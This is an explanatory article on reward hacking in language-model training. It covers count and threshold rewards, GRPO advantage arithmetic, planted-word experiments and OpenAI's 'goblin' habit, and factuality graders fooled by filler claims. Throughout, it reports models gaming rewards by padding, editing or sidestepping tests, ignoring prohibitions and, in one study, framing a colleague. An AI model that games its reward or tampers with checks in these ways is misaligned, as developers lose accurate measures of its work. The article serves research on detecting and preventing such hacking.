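# Reward hacking of count-based and threshold-based rewards in language-model training

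## How count-based and threshold-based rewards train a language model

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system scores well on its reward as written but doesn't do what its designers intended. Developers often train language models on rewards that count something in the output, such as facts, reasoning steps, keywords or passed tests. Other rewards jump when the output meets a threshold, such as passing every check or staying within a length limit. A model can learn to raise the count or meet the threshold without doing the work that the designers hoped to measure.

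### From prompt to update

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For any prompt, it gives some probability to every possible continuation. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy.

Training repeats a loop, which *ReSyn* (2026) describes for reasoning problems. The training program draws a question, and the model writes several complete answers, called rollouts. A grader, which may be an ordinary program or another model, gives each rollout a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more likely and low-reward rollouts less likely.

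*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reasoning models built by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first, R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, or 512 graded answers. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model had no worked solutions to imitate during this training, so nearly all the information about what the designers wanted came from the reward, which is fine as long as the reward correctly reflects what they wanted.

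An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as a correct answer, while a process reward model scores each step of a solution. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write the objective for training a language model on these step scores as their expected sum. If most of the scores are positive, the sum grows with the number of steps, so this reward is already a kind of count.

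### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

The definition at the start is looser than those in the literature. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward from the proxy, the imperfect substitute used in training, and call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This requirement is so strong that, over the set of all policies that choose their actions with some randomness, a pair of rewards meets it only if one of them is constant, and a model can't learn anything from a constant reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects another of their theorems but keeps their milder result that, for a finite set of policies and under a technical condition, some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

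Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition that is easier to check experimentally. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward, and hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than a reference policy, typically the model before training. A model that pads its answers without making them worse is not hacking under this definition, but it is under the looser one if the designers wanted better answers and got longer ones. The looser definition is more useful for count-based rewards because much of what goes wrong with them is wasted output rather than a collapse in quality.

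People usually quote Goodhart's law, the general idea behind this kind of reward hacking, as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which increasing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. For counts, the most relevant mechanism is probably the one that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates with answer length. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no more informative. The same applies to facts, citations and reasoning steps, since good answers may contain more of them without being good because of them.

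### Four shapes of reward

Let $n$ be the number of times the rewarded feature appears in an output.

A count-based reward pays a fixed amount $w$ for each appearance:

$$R = w\,n$$

On a graph this is a straight line that climbs for as long as the output can grow.

A ratio reward pays for the share of counted items that are good, with $g$ good items among $N$ in all:

$$R = g/N$$

When the reward is the share of items that are good, it rises quickly and then flattens toward 1 as good items accumulate and the number of bad ones stays fixed. A solution with nine correct steps out of ten scores 0.9, while a solution with only one step, which is correct, scores 1, so a model can raise its score by adding safe items or by attempting less. DeepSeek used this kind of reward to stop its model from mixing English and Chinese, scoring the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.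 *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this slightly reduced performance, which the company accepted to make the reasoning more readable.

A threshold-based reward pays only when the measured quantity reaches a mark $m$:

$$R = 1 \text{ if } n \ge m, \text{ and } R = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The graph of a threshold-based reward is flat at a low value, rises vertically at the threshold (the jump, or cliff), and is flat again at a higher value. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", used this shape, giving a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for anything else. A length limit reverses the shape, because the output earns its reward by staying under the threshold.

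A capped count pays per item up to a cap $c$ and nothing beyond it:

$$R = w \min(n, c)$$

A capped count-based reward rises with the count up to a maximum, then stays flat. Like a threshold-based reward, it gives nothing extra for going past that point, but an output that falls short still earns partial reward.

Designers often add several rewards together. R1-Zero's reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that work, gives typical values of 1 for a correct answer or format and 0 or −1 for a wrong one.

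### Why designers choose counts and marks

The R1-Zero run needed about 5.3 million grades (512 answers times 10,400 steps). Hiring people to grade that many answers would have cost too much. A program that counts matches or runs tests can grade answers automatically, and anyone can read the program to check what it rewards.

Rule-based grading also had a reputation for being hard to exploit. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called it resistant to manipulation, and *DeepSeek-R1* avoided neural reward models (models trained to predict a quality score) on reasoning tasks, citing their susceptibility to reward hacking in large-scale training. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) dropped even the format reward, giving a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Its preliminary experiments suggested that more complicated rewards were unnecessary and could allow hacking.

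Rewards computed by a program owe most of their good reputation to one favourable case, comparing a final answer with a known correct one. That reputation does not carry over to every reward a program can compute. A keyword counter is as exact as an answer checker, but it measures something much further from what people want. Programs can also reward the wrong thing in code and mathematics. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a checker that runs only the visible tests, or accepts printed output as evidence of correctness, can reward code that does not do the job. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that checking only the final answer gives a correct guess the same score as a sound derivation.

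Counts can give the training algorithm a signal where thresholds give none. If every rollout misses the threshold, every reward is zero, and the algorithm has no basis for favoring one rollout over another. For this situation, Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, recommends partial credit, then a correctness condition once the model starts to hack the combined reward. In one of the book's examples, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Threshold rewards can also fail by saturating. In the experiments of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), where the model had to satisfy executable policy rules, outcome-only rewards saturated within a few steps and provided little training signal afterwards.

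### One group of four answers

How a reward turns into a change in the model depends on the algorithm. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper version of an older method. The older method trains a second large model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The difference between a rollout's reward and the baseline is its advantage:

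$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is easier to discuss after the example.

Suppose a model answers one prompt four times, and a rewarded feature appears 2, 3, 3 and 8 times in the answers. If the reward equals the count, the answers receive 2, 3, 3 and 8, an average of 4. If the reward is 1 for reaching five and 0 otherwise, they receive 0, 0, 0 and 1, an average of 0.25. If the reward is the count capped at five, they receive 2, 3, 3 and 5, an average of 3.25.

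| Answer | Features | Advantage, count | Advantage, threshold at five | Advantage, count capped at five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 8 | +4 | +0.75 | +1.75 |

The sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes an answer more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. Under all three rewards, the update makes the fourth answer more likely and the other three less likely. With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so the update reinforces the entire fourth answer, including its tone, layout, and repetitions as well as whatever produced the eight features.

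A model might earn the same higher count by finding five more relevant facts than usual, by restating three facts under new headings, or by adding true remarks about a neighbouring subject. The advantages are identical in each case, because the grader passes on only a number. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that even the complete record of training on such rewards does not help detect wrong answers that the grader accepted, and that it can leave correctness impossible to determine.

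The two rewards differ when an honest answer competes with an inflated one. If the third answer instead had five useful items, and the eight in the fourth were mostly repetition, a count-based reward would give the four answers advantages of −2.5, −1.5, +0.5 and +3.5. The inflated answer would get seven times the advantage of the honest one. With a threshold of five, both would get +0.5, so the reward would neither favour nor discourage inflation here. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes training on pass-or-fail rewards as a filter that changes the accepted answers' total probability but not their relative probabilities. Its main finding is that learning that carries over from one prompt to another can also suppress or amplify hacking. Without that effect, a model would keep whatever hacks it started with.

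The rewards also differ in when they stop encouraging more features. Suppose training has succeeded and the four answers now contain 8, 8, 8 and 12 features. The threshold and the capped count each give all four answers the same reward, so the advantages are zero and neither encourages more features. The plain count gives advantages of −1, −1, −1 and +3, so the model keeps learning to produce more. If the answers instead contain 2, 3, 3 and 4 features, the threshold gives them all a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing, while the plain count still gives the fourth answer an advantage of +1. A designer whose threshold-based run stalls at zero therefore has a good reason to switch to a plain count, but that reward will keep encouraging more features even after the answers have enough.

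Dividing by the standard deviation would hide some of this. In the original group of four, the fourth answer's advantage becomes nearly the same under both rewards, about +1.71 under the count and +1.73 under the threshold. After the division, no single advantage in a group of four can exceed the square root of three (about 1.73), even if the fourth answer contains eighty features. The division therefore limits the influence of one extreme rollout but never changes the direction of that influence.

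There are independent reasons not to divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the division gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and they proposed using only the difference from the mean. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups and pass-or-fail rewards, an improvement on a prompt with success rate $p$ gets a weight of exactly $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A prompt that the model passes 1% of the time therefore gets about five times as much weight as one it passes half the time. This helps reinforce rare correct answers, but it should reinforce a rare exploit just as much, since the weight depends only on the pass rate. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also uses undivided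 advantages, partly because in a group of two the division keeps only the sign of the difference, so one extra item produces the same advantage as fifty.

### Gaming a measurement and altering it

In the four-answer example, the grader correctly counts eight features in the fourth answer. If that answer is poor, the fault lies in what the designers chose to count. The typical result is padding, which is material that a model adds to raise the count rather than to serve the task. *HARVE* (2026), which edits reward models to make them harder to fool, lists examples from legal writing, including Latin maxims without substance and real citations that do not support the argument. *VTool-R1* (2025) trained a model to work with images and tried rewarding it for successful tool calls. The model produced calls that superficially met the criterion but contributed nothing to its reasoning. When incorrect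 calls were penalised instead, the model avoided tools entirely.

A model can also interfere with the measurement of its reward, for example by editing the tests that judge its code. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called this reward tampering and used "reward gaming" for the exploitation of a badly specified but intact reward. A better reward can remedy gaming, whereas tampering calls for protecting the software and hardware that compute the reward. Tampering was mostly theoretical for years, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set aside active manipulation of the proxy because its models were not powerful enough for it. It has become a practical problem with coding agents, which run commands and edit files. *FrogNano* (2026), on the training of a small coding agent, has a separate detection category for patches or commands that alter which tests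 run, how the test software collects them or what they assert, and it treats a confirmed case as a hack by itself.

With code, it can be hard to tell gaming a measurement from altering it. A program that recognises the visible tests and returns the expected values is gaming the measurement, because it leaves the tests intact, while a program that deletes a failing test has altered the measurement. In practice, the two differ in the access they require. A model can inflate a count of facts, steps or keywords just by writing text, but it can rewrite a test only if its developers let it reach the file.

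## Rewards for a keyword: how a model finds and adopts a rewarded word

A single word is about the simplest thing to reward. A program can detect it without error, and if the prompt never asks for the word, the reward is the only likely cause of its spread through a model's output. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports experiments that use these properties to follow a hack from its first appearance. Prime Intellect offers hosted reinforcement learning, and it published the post in May alongside free credits for people who wanted to run similar experiments.

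### A writing task with a hidden reward

The company trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. It reports that the training cost $0.64 and took 30 minutes. Most of the prompts imitated IFEval, a benchmark of writing instructions that a program can check. One of them called for a short response about the benefits of exercise that met nine conditions, including exactly five sentences, 8 to 15 words per sentence, no commas, no capitals and the word "energy" at least twice.

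The checks on these conditions gave the visible reward $V$. The hidden reward $H$ was 1 if the response contained a planted word, such as "silver", and 0 if it did not. Training used a weighted sum of the two:

$$R = (1 - w)\,V + w\,H$$

The prompt mentioned neither the hidden reward nor the planted word. The weight $w$ set how much the hidden reward counted, but Prime Intellect doesn't give its value, so it is hard to judge how strongly the total reward favored the hack. At $w = 0.5$, a response that contains "silver" and fails every check would score as much as a perfect response without the word.

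The hidden reward has a threshold of one appearance, so the experiments show how a model finds a rewarded feature but not how often it would repeat the feature if every appearance were rewarded.

### Common words and rare ones

Prime Intellect tested how much it matters whether the model already uses the rewarded word. It dropped the visible checks and asked only for a story about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded one word, and the company picked the words by trial and error to range from natural to far-fetched.

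| Rewarded word | Share of outputs before training | Steps until half of outputs contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Models take longer to adopt rare words because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a word after the model has produced it. With batches of 128 stories, "forgotten" should appear about ten times at the first step, while "Tuesday" should appear about once every five steps.

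According to Prime Intellect, when the starting share is above about 1%, each doubling saves three to five steps, and below that the relationship flattens. The table supports the first claim, at roughly three steps per doubling, but not the second. Going from "midnight" down to "copper" adds about 12 steps per halving, and the next halving, from "copper" to "Tuesday", adds over 55. The low starting shares are also rough. They match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, so the true rate for "Tuesday" could be several times higher or lower.

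The company also concludes that rarity gives no protection, since "Tuesday" was in nearly half of the outputs by step 100 and its share was still rising. This is convincing for single words, because a language model gives every word some probability. But an exploit that takes several coordinated steps may be so unlikely that it never appears in a run of realistic length. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight off-the-shelf models arithmetic puzzles along with the file that checked the answers, and only two learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

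Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 worked examples, of which roughly 1.2% showed cheating. Several of them picked up the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, though Llama 3.1 8B still did not. When they raised the share of cheating while keeping the number of examples fixed, the hack appeared earlier. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports that hacks were harder to elicit by reinforcement learning than expected, which the research group suspects is a trait of the Qwen 3 models it used. Starting frequency seems to matter for these exploits as it does for words, but a model that starts with a low frequency can fail to learn the exploit at all, not just learn it later.

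### The take-off

In the runs that rewarded "silver", the share of outputs containing the word stayed near zero at first, then climbed to about half over roughly 20 steps. After that it stayed above half, and the hidden reward saturated as nearly every response earned it. Prime Intellect also tracked the variance of the hidden reward among the responses in each group. In every run with reward hacking, this variance peaked within two steps of take-off, when between 34% and 58% of outputs contained the word.

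The company treats the peak as the mechanism behind the hack, but most of it is arithmetic. If a share $p$ of outputs contains the word, a reward of 1 or 0 has variance

$$p(1 - p)$$

which is largest at $p = 0.5$, and the company defines take-off as the point where the share crosses 0.5. The formula does help explain why the climb is so steep once it begins, since the variance is about 0.0016 for a word in 0.16% of outputs, 0.01 for one in 1%, and 0.25 for one in half. It is little use as an early warning, because anyone who can compute the variance of the hidden reward can already count the word.

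Developers who don't know what their reward is favouring might learn more from its side effects on other words. Rewarding "Tuesday" in the forest stories changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points each. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The model moved from fairy tales towards adventure stories with more specific detail, apparently because a weekday fits better there. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such shift, since a forest story can include a copper key without changing the plot.

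### How the visible reward changes the speed

Prime Intellect then kept the prompt and the hidden reward fixed and changed how the checks produced the visible reward.

| Visible reward | Its course during training | Steps until half of outputs contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| Response must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Response must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
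| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when all responses failed or all passed the visible task, so that only the hidden reward differed between them (the mathematics is in "Why a jump in the reward invites exploitation"). Prime Intellect describes the two rewards as competing for a limited amount of gradient, the signal that changes the model's parameters, so the hidden reward gets whatever the visible reward doesn't use.

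This competition can arise when each response's advantage, its difference from the group's mean reward, is divided by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, the word contributes the same amount whatever the visible reward is, because the formula adds the two rewards. With $w = 0.2$ and a group of four responses in which only the fourth contains "silver", the word always adds 0.15 to that response's advantage before division. After division, the fourth response's advantage is +1.73 if all four score zero on the visible task. If their visible scores are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the fourth gets only about +1.03, and the third, which did the task best, gets +0.65.

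A visible reward that still varies can therefore weaken the hidden one's effect when the algorithm rescales advantages or limits the total size of an update. Otherwise, the visible reward slows the hack only if writing the word lowers that reward. Prime Intellect's experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Some of the step counts also don't fit the explanation. The average of all checks improved more during training than the average of seven, yet the word took off 19 steps sooner. The company gives one figure per setting and no error ranges. In its later run with no system message, the word took off after 64 steps, against 58 for the average of all checks. If the two runs used the same settings, chance alone can move the result by several steps, and the gap between 47 and 51 means very little, though the gap between 38 and 77 is probably real.

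The company also added a condition that no word may contain the letter "v". "Silver" breaks this condition, but the model adopted the word more readily than before (the post gives no step count). Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the condition lowered the highest visible score the model could realistically reach. According to the company, once that score stopped improving, the model could learn only from the hidden reward.

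The weights may also have mattered. If the ban on "v" is one of ten averaged checks, breaking it lowers the reward by $(1-w)/10$ and the planted word raises it by $w$, so the hack increases the total reward whenever $w$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. A response that already contains "have" or "every" gets no further penalty for adding "silver".

Prime Intellect argues from these results that reward hacking is a problem of training dynamics, and that the usual view of it as a specification problem is incomplete. The results support a modest version of this claim. The same hidden reward took twice as long to win out under one visible reward as under another, and a developer who looked at both runs at step 50 would have formed very different impressions of them.

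The post's conclusion wrongly describes these as outcomes of the same reward function. Passing every check and averaging the checks are different rewards, and choosing between them is part of specification. The word also appeared in half of outputs within 100 steps in all five settings. The visible task affected when the model hacked, while the term $wH$ created the incentive to hack.

The company advises choosing tasks of moderate difficulty and checking, before a large run, that any added condition leaves the task achievable. This seems most useful when developers don't know which loophole they have left open, but it may only delay the hack. The company leaves tests of actual mitigations, and of rewards that vary continuously, to future work. All its models had one or three billion parameters, and the hack was a planted word that the model either used or didn't.

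### Warnings in the prompt

Prime Intellect also tried adding an instruction to the prompt, either telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours or giving it permission to optimise for any scoring pattern. The 1B model took off at step 64 with no added instruction, step 41 with the ban and step 51 with permission. A 3B model took off at step 66 with no added instruction and step 53 with the ban, but did not take off within 100 steps with permission.

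The ban on metals sped up the hack in both models. The company suggests that naming metals made metal words more likely despite the "do not", which is plausible for models this small. However, the post's summary presents the result as a failure of instructions not to reward hack, although the instruction only banned a topic and did not mention rewards or honesty.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested a more direct warning on AI agents doing machine-learning tasks with deliberately planted, optional shortcuts. Judges classified 57.1% of the final submissions as reward hacking. A rule in the prompt about valid work lowered the rate by 6.21 percentage points on average, but DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 points more often with the rule.

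Warnings work less well when the model is still learning from the reward. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov added an emphatic prohibition partway through a run on hackable coding tasks. The hack rate dipped but soon recovered, and the model never mentioned the prohibition in its written reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom described the available hacks to their models and asked the models not to use them, but all the models learned to hack in most settings. A model gets more reward when it ignores the warning, so training teaches it to do so.

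### "Absolutely", with and without reasoning

A larger model can also adopt a planted word when its main reward is a judgement of quality. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on everyday requests. The thinking model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the other answered directly. A reward model scored the responses. For this experiment, the researchers added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of reward, to every response that contained "absolutely". They recorded the share of rollouts with the word.

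| Step | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Both models ended up using the word almost every time. The thinking model got there about 30 steps sooner, even though it used the word less often at the start, so a word's starting frequency doesn't predict which of two models will adopt it first. Perhaps a model that plans its answer can learn to include the word in its plan, but the experiment didn't test this and compared only one pair of models.

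The result also suggests that a model can adopt a rewarded word even when it still has room to improve on the main task. The same kind of training without the bonus considerably improved the models' scores on chat benchmarks, so the quality reward could still have risen substantially. Yet a bonus of half a standard deviation was enough for the rewarded word to take over. The step counts aren't comparable with Prime Intellect's because Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher.

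Bhaskar and colleagues then looked for habits that nobody had planted, by comparing each model's responses before and after ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Change after training | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +166 words | +170 words |
| Bullet points per response | +6.83 | +3.10 |
| Responses ending with an offer of further help or similar bait | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
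| Responses that praise themselves | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

The model without thinking added more than twice as many bullet points, while the thinking model praised its own answers more, for example by calling them comprehensive. These figures are weaker evidence of hacking than the planted word, because some readers want bullet points and a longer answer can be a better one. It is harder to see how self-praise helps a reader.

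### A rewarded word in a commercial product

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which nobody intended to reward a word. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality for the chatbot. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of the product.

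OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy style. When its staff compared outputs for the same task, they found that the reward tended to score those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Although no rule counted mentions of creatures, the reward scored them higher often enough for the model to learn to use them, much as it would have with an explicit bonus.

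The habit spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. As mentions of goblins and gremlins rose in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate example responses. It describes a feedback loop in which one model's rewarded outputs become examples for further training, which strengthens the habit.

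In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality, and mentions then fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training and still showed the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. This is a company's account of its own product, and it includes no training run that differed only in the reward. But it shows that a rewarded word can also spread in large models and without a planted bonus.

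### From counted phrases to wider misconduct

A stray "goblin" does little harm, but a model that learns to game a word count might also learn to cheat, deceive or sabotage where that matters. Taylor and colleagues tested this in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). Their dataset has 1,073 tasks of 35 types, and only 100 of the tasks involve coding. Each prompt states a grading method that the model can exploit. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gives the example of a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful".

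Taylor and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Their models imitated conversations in which an assistant exploited the grading, so they never discovered a hack by trial and error or earned a reward for one. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, the fine-tuned models went on to hack unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic and more serious ones, and some also became misaligned in ways unrelated to reward hacking.

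Reinforcement learning has given weaker and less consistent results. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding tasks. Both learned to hack and did so more often on tasks they hadn't seen, including the non-software parts of *School of Reward Hacks*. Their scores stayed near zero on tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov also report that both models became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. The training method may therefore be part of why reinforcement learning didn't have this effect, although the two kinds of training also differed in content.

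Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found some wider misconduct after reinforcement learning on hackable coding problems. The overall misconduct rate reached 14.8% in the worst run, mostly because of one test in which the model could frame a colleague, and was much lower in other runs. The worst run also included earlier training on synthetic documents about reward hacking. In two of the four models, such documents raised the misconduct rate before any reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say how much the hacking itself contributed.

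Hacking doesn't always carry over from code to counted phrases either. Khursheed and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20b with reinforcement learning on hackable coding tasks, and its hack rate on separate, impossible coding problems rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on *School of Reward Hacks*, though the model already hacked those tasks often before training. Versions that first learned written principles, including one against gaming evaluations, still learned to hack the code but hacked *School of Reward Hacks* less than the original model.

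All three of these reinforcement learning studies rewarded models for passing coding tasks (see "Rewards for passing tests and other pass marks"), and none rewarded a word or a count of phrases. No one has yet tested whether a model that learns to hack a keyword reward through reinforcement learning would go on to wider misconduct. The closest case is OpenAI's. The company reports that mentions of goblins spread to other personalities, and it does not mention any other misconduct.

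## Rewards for supported facts: true statements that do not answer the question

No program can recognise true facts as reliably as it can find a particular word in a response, so developers who want to reward true facts use language models and web searches to check an answer piece by piece. This reward discourages invented facts, but a model can also raise it by writing true statements that have little to do with the question.

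### How a grader counts facts

Most graders for long answers use a language model to split the answer into atomic claims, each with a single piece of information. For example, "Bellevue Hospital opened in 1736 and stands on First Avenue" contains two claims. The grader then searches for evidence on each claim and uses a language model to judge whether the evidence supports it. If $F$ of the $T$ claims are supported, the answer's factual precision is $F/T$. VeriScore, the grader used in most of the work below, extracts only claims that a search could verify and looks for evidence with Google.

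The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per response, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) cut the time to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, using 32 GPUs for the checking alone.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested VeriScore against human judgement. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but 65% of those it had rejected. It therefore rejects some true claims but rarely accepts a false one.

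None of these checks test whether a claim answers the question. A biography of a garden designer earns as much credit for saying that garden designers consider the climate as for giving the designer's date of birth. Amatya and colleagues call a supported but irrelevant claim a filler claim. Repetition also earns credit. In one biography, VeriScore gave credit twice for the statement that a woman was a community leader, because the second version had a different article before "community".

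### A reward with three terms

Precision is a ratio reward, so a model can get a perfect score by stating a single correct fact. Rewarding the number of facts as well doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in response to every question, which would be accurate, detailed and useless. Their reward therefore has a third term for relevance:

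$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J$$

Here $J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the weights on detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The judge is the model before training, which writes its own answer and then compares the given answer with the reference. Its instructions are to ignore length and not to check facts.

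Chen and colleagues added the 1 in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that it also makes the first term rise with the number of claims when precision stays the same. One correct claim out of one gives 0.5, while fifty out of fifty give 0.98. This removes much of the advantage of very short answers, but it also slightly rewards length.

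Suppose an answer makes ten claims and eight have support. The first term is 8/11, or 0.727. If the model adds ten true statements about something else, the term rises to 18/21, or 0.857, although the two unsupported claims remain and the reader learns nothing more about the question.

The following table compares this answer with some alternatives. It uses $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$, one of the settings Chen and colleagues consider reasonable, and assumes the judge prefers the two relevant answers to the reference and rejects the other two.

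| Answer | Precision term | Detail term | Relevance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 claims supported | 0.727 | 0.022 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| The same, plus 10 filler claims | 0.857 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 18 true claims, all off-topic | 0.947 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.98 |
| The first answer without its 2 errors | 0.889 | 0.022 | 0.1 | 1.01 |

Deleting the errors earns the highest reward, but the model has to identify which claims are wrong. To add filler, it only has to produce other true statements. Even when the judge detects the filler and withholds its 0.1, the padded answer scores higher than the original.

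The logarithm does little to prevent this. It makes each further supported claim add less to the reward, so that going from 10 to 20 claims adds about as much as going from 100 to 200, but each one still adds something. In the example, the ten filler claims raise $\log(1+F)$ from 2.20 to 2.94, which adds another 0.007 to the reward at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.075 at $\lambda = 0.1$. This bonus is smaller than a plain count would give, but the logarithm has no effect on the 0.13 that the filler adds through the precision term.

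The relevance term protects least against filler in short answers with many errors, where filler raises precision the most. Models tend to write such answers about unfamiliar subjects. If 30 of 40 claims have support, ten filler claims add only 0.05 to the precision term, and it would take 25 to make up for losing the judge's 0.1. If all 30 of 30 claims have support, no amount of filler can make up for that loss.

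Chen and colleagues saw this in an early experiment when they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on both precision and detail.

### What happened under each version of the reward

For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 3,000 questions, each paired with the most precise of ten sampled responses. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more questions with four rollouts each, using the form of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation.

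The next table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer better than the original model's, so 50% means no overall difference. GPT-4o is a stronger model than the judge used in training.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
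| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second version with training scores best on factuality and worst on win rate. Chen and colleagues examined its answers and found that it had raised both precision and detail with general statements that were correct but less relevant. Adding the relevance term to the precision term lowered precision by only 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 11 points. When detail was weighted heavily, the win rate fell below 50% again, even with the relevance term. They chose precision plus relevance, without the logarithmic term, for their main model.

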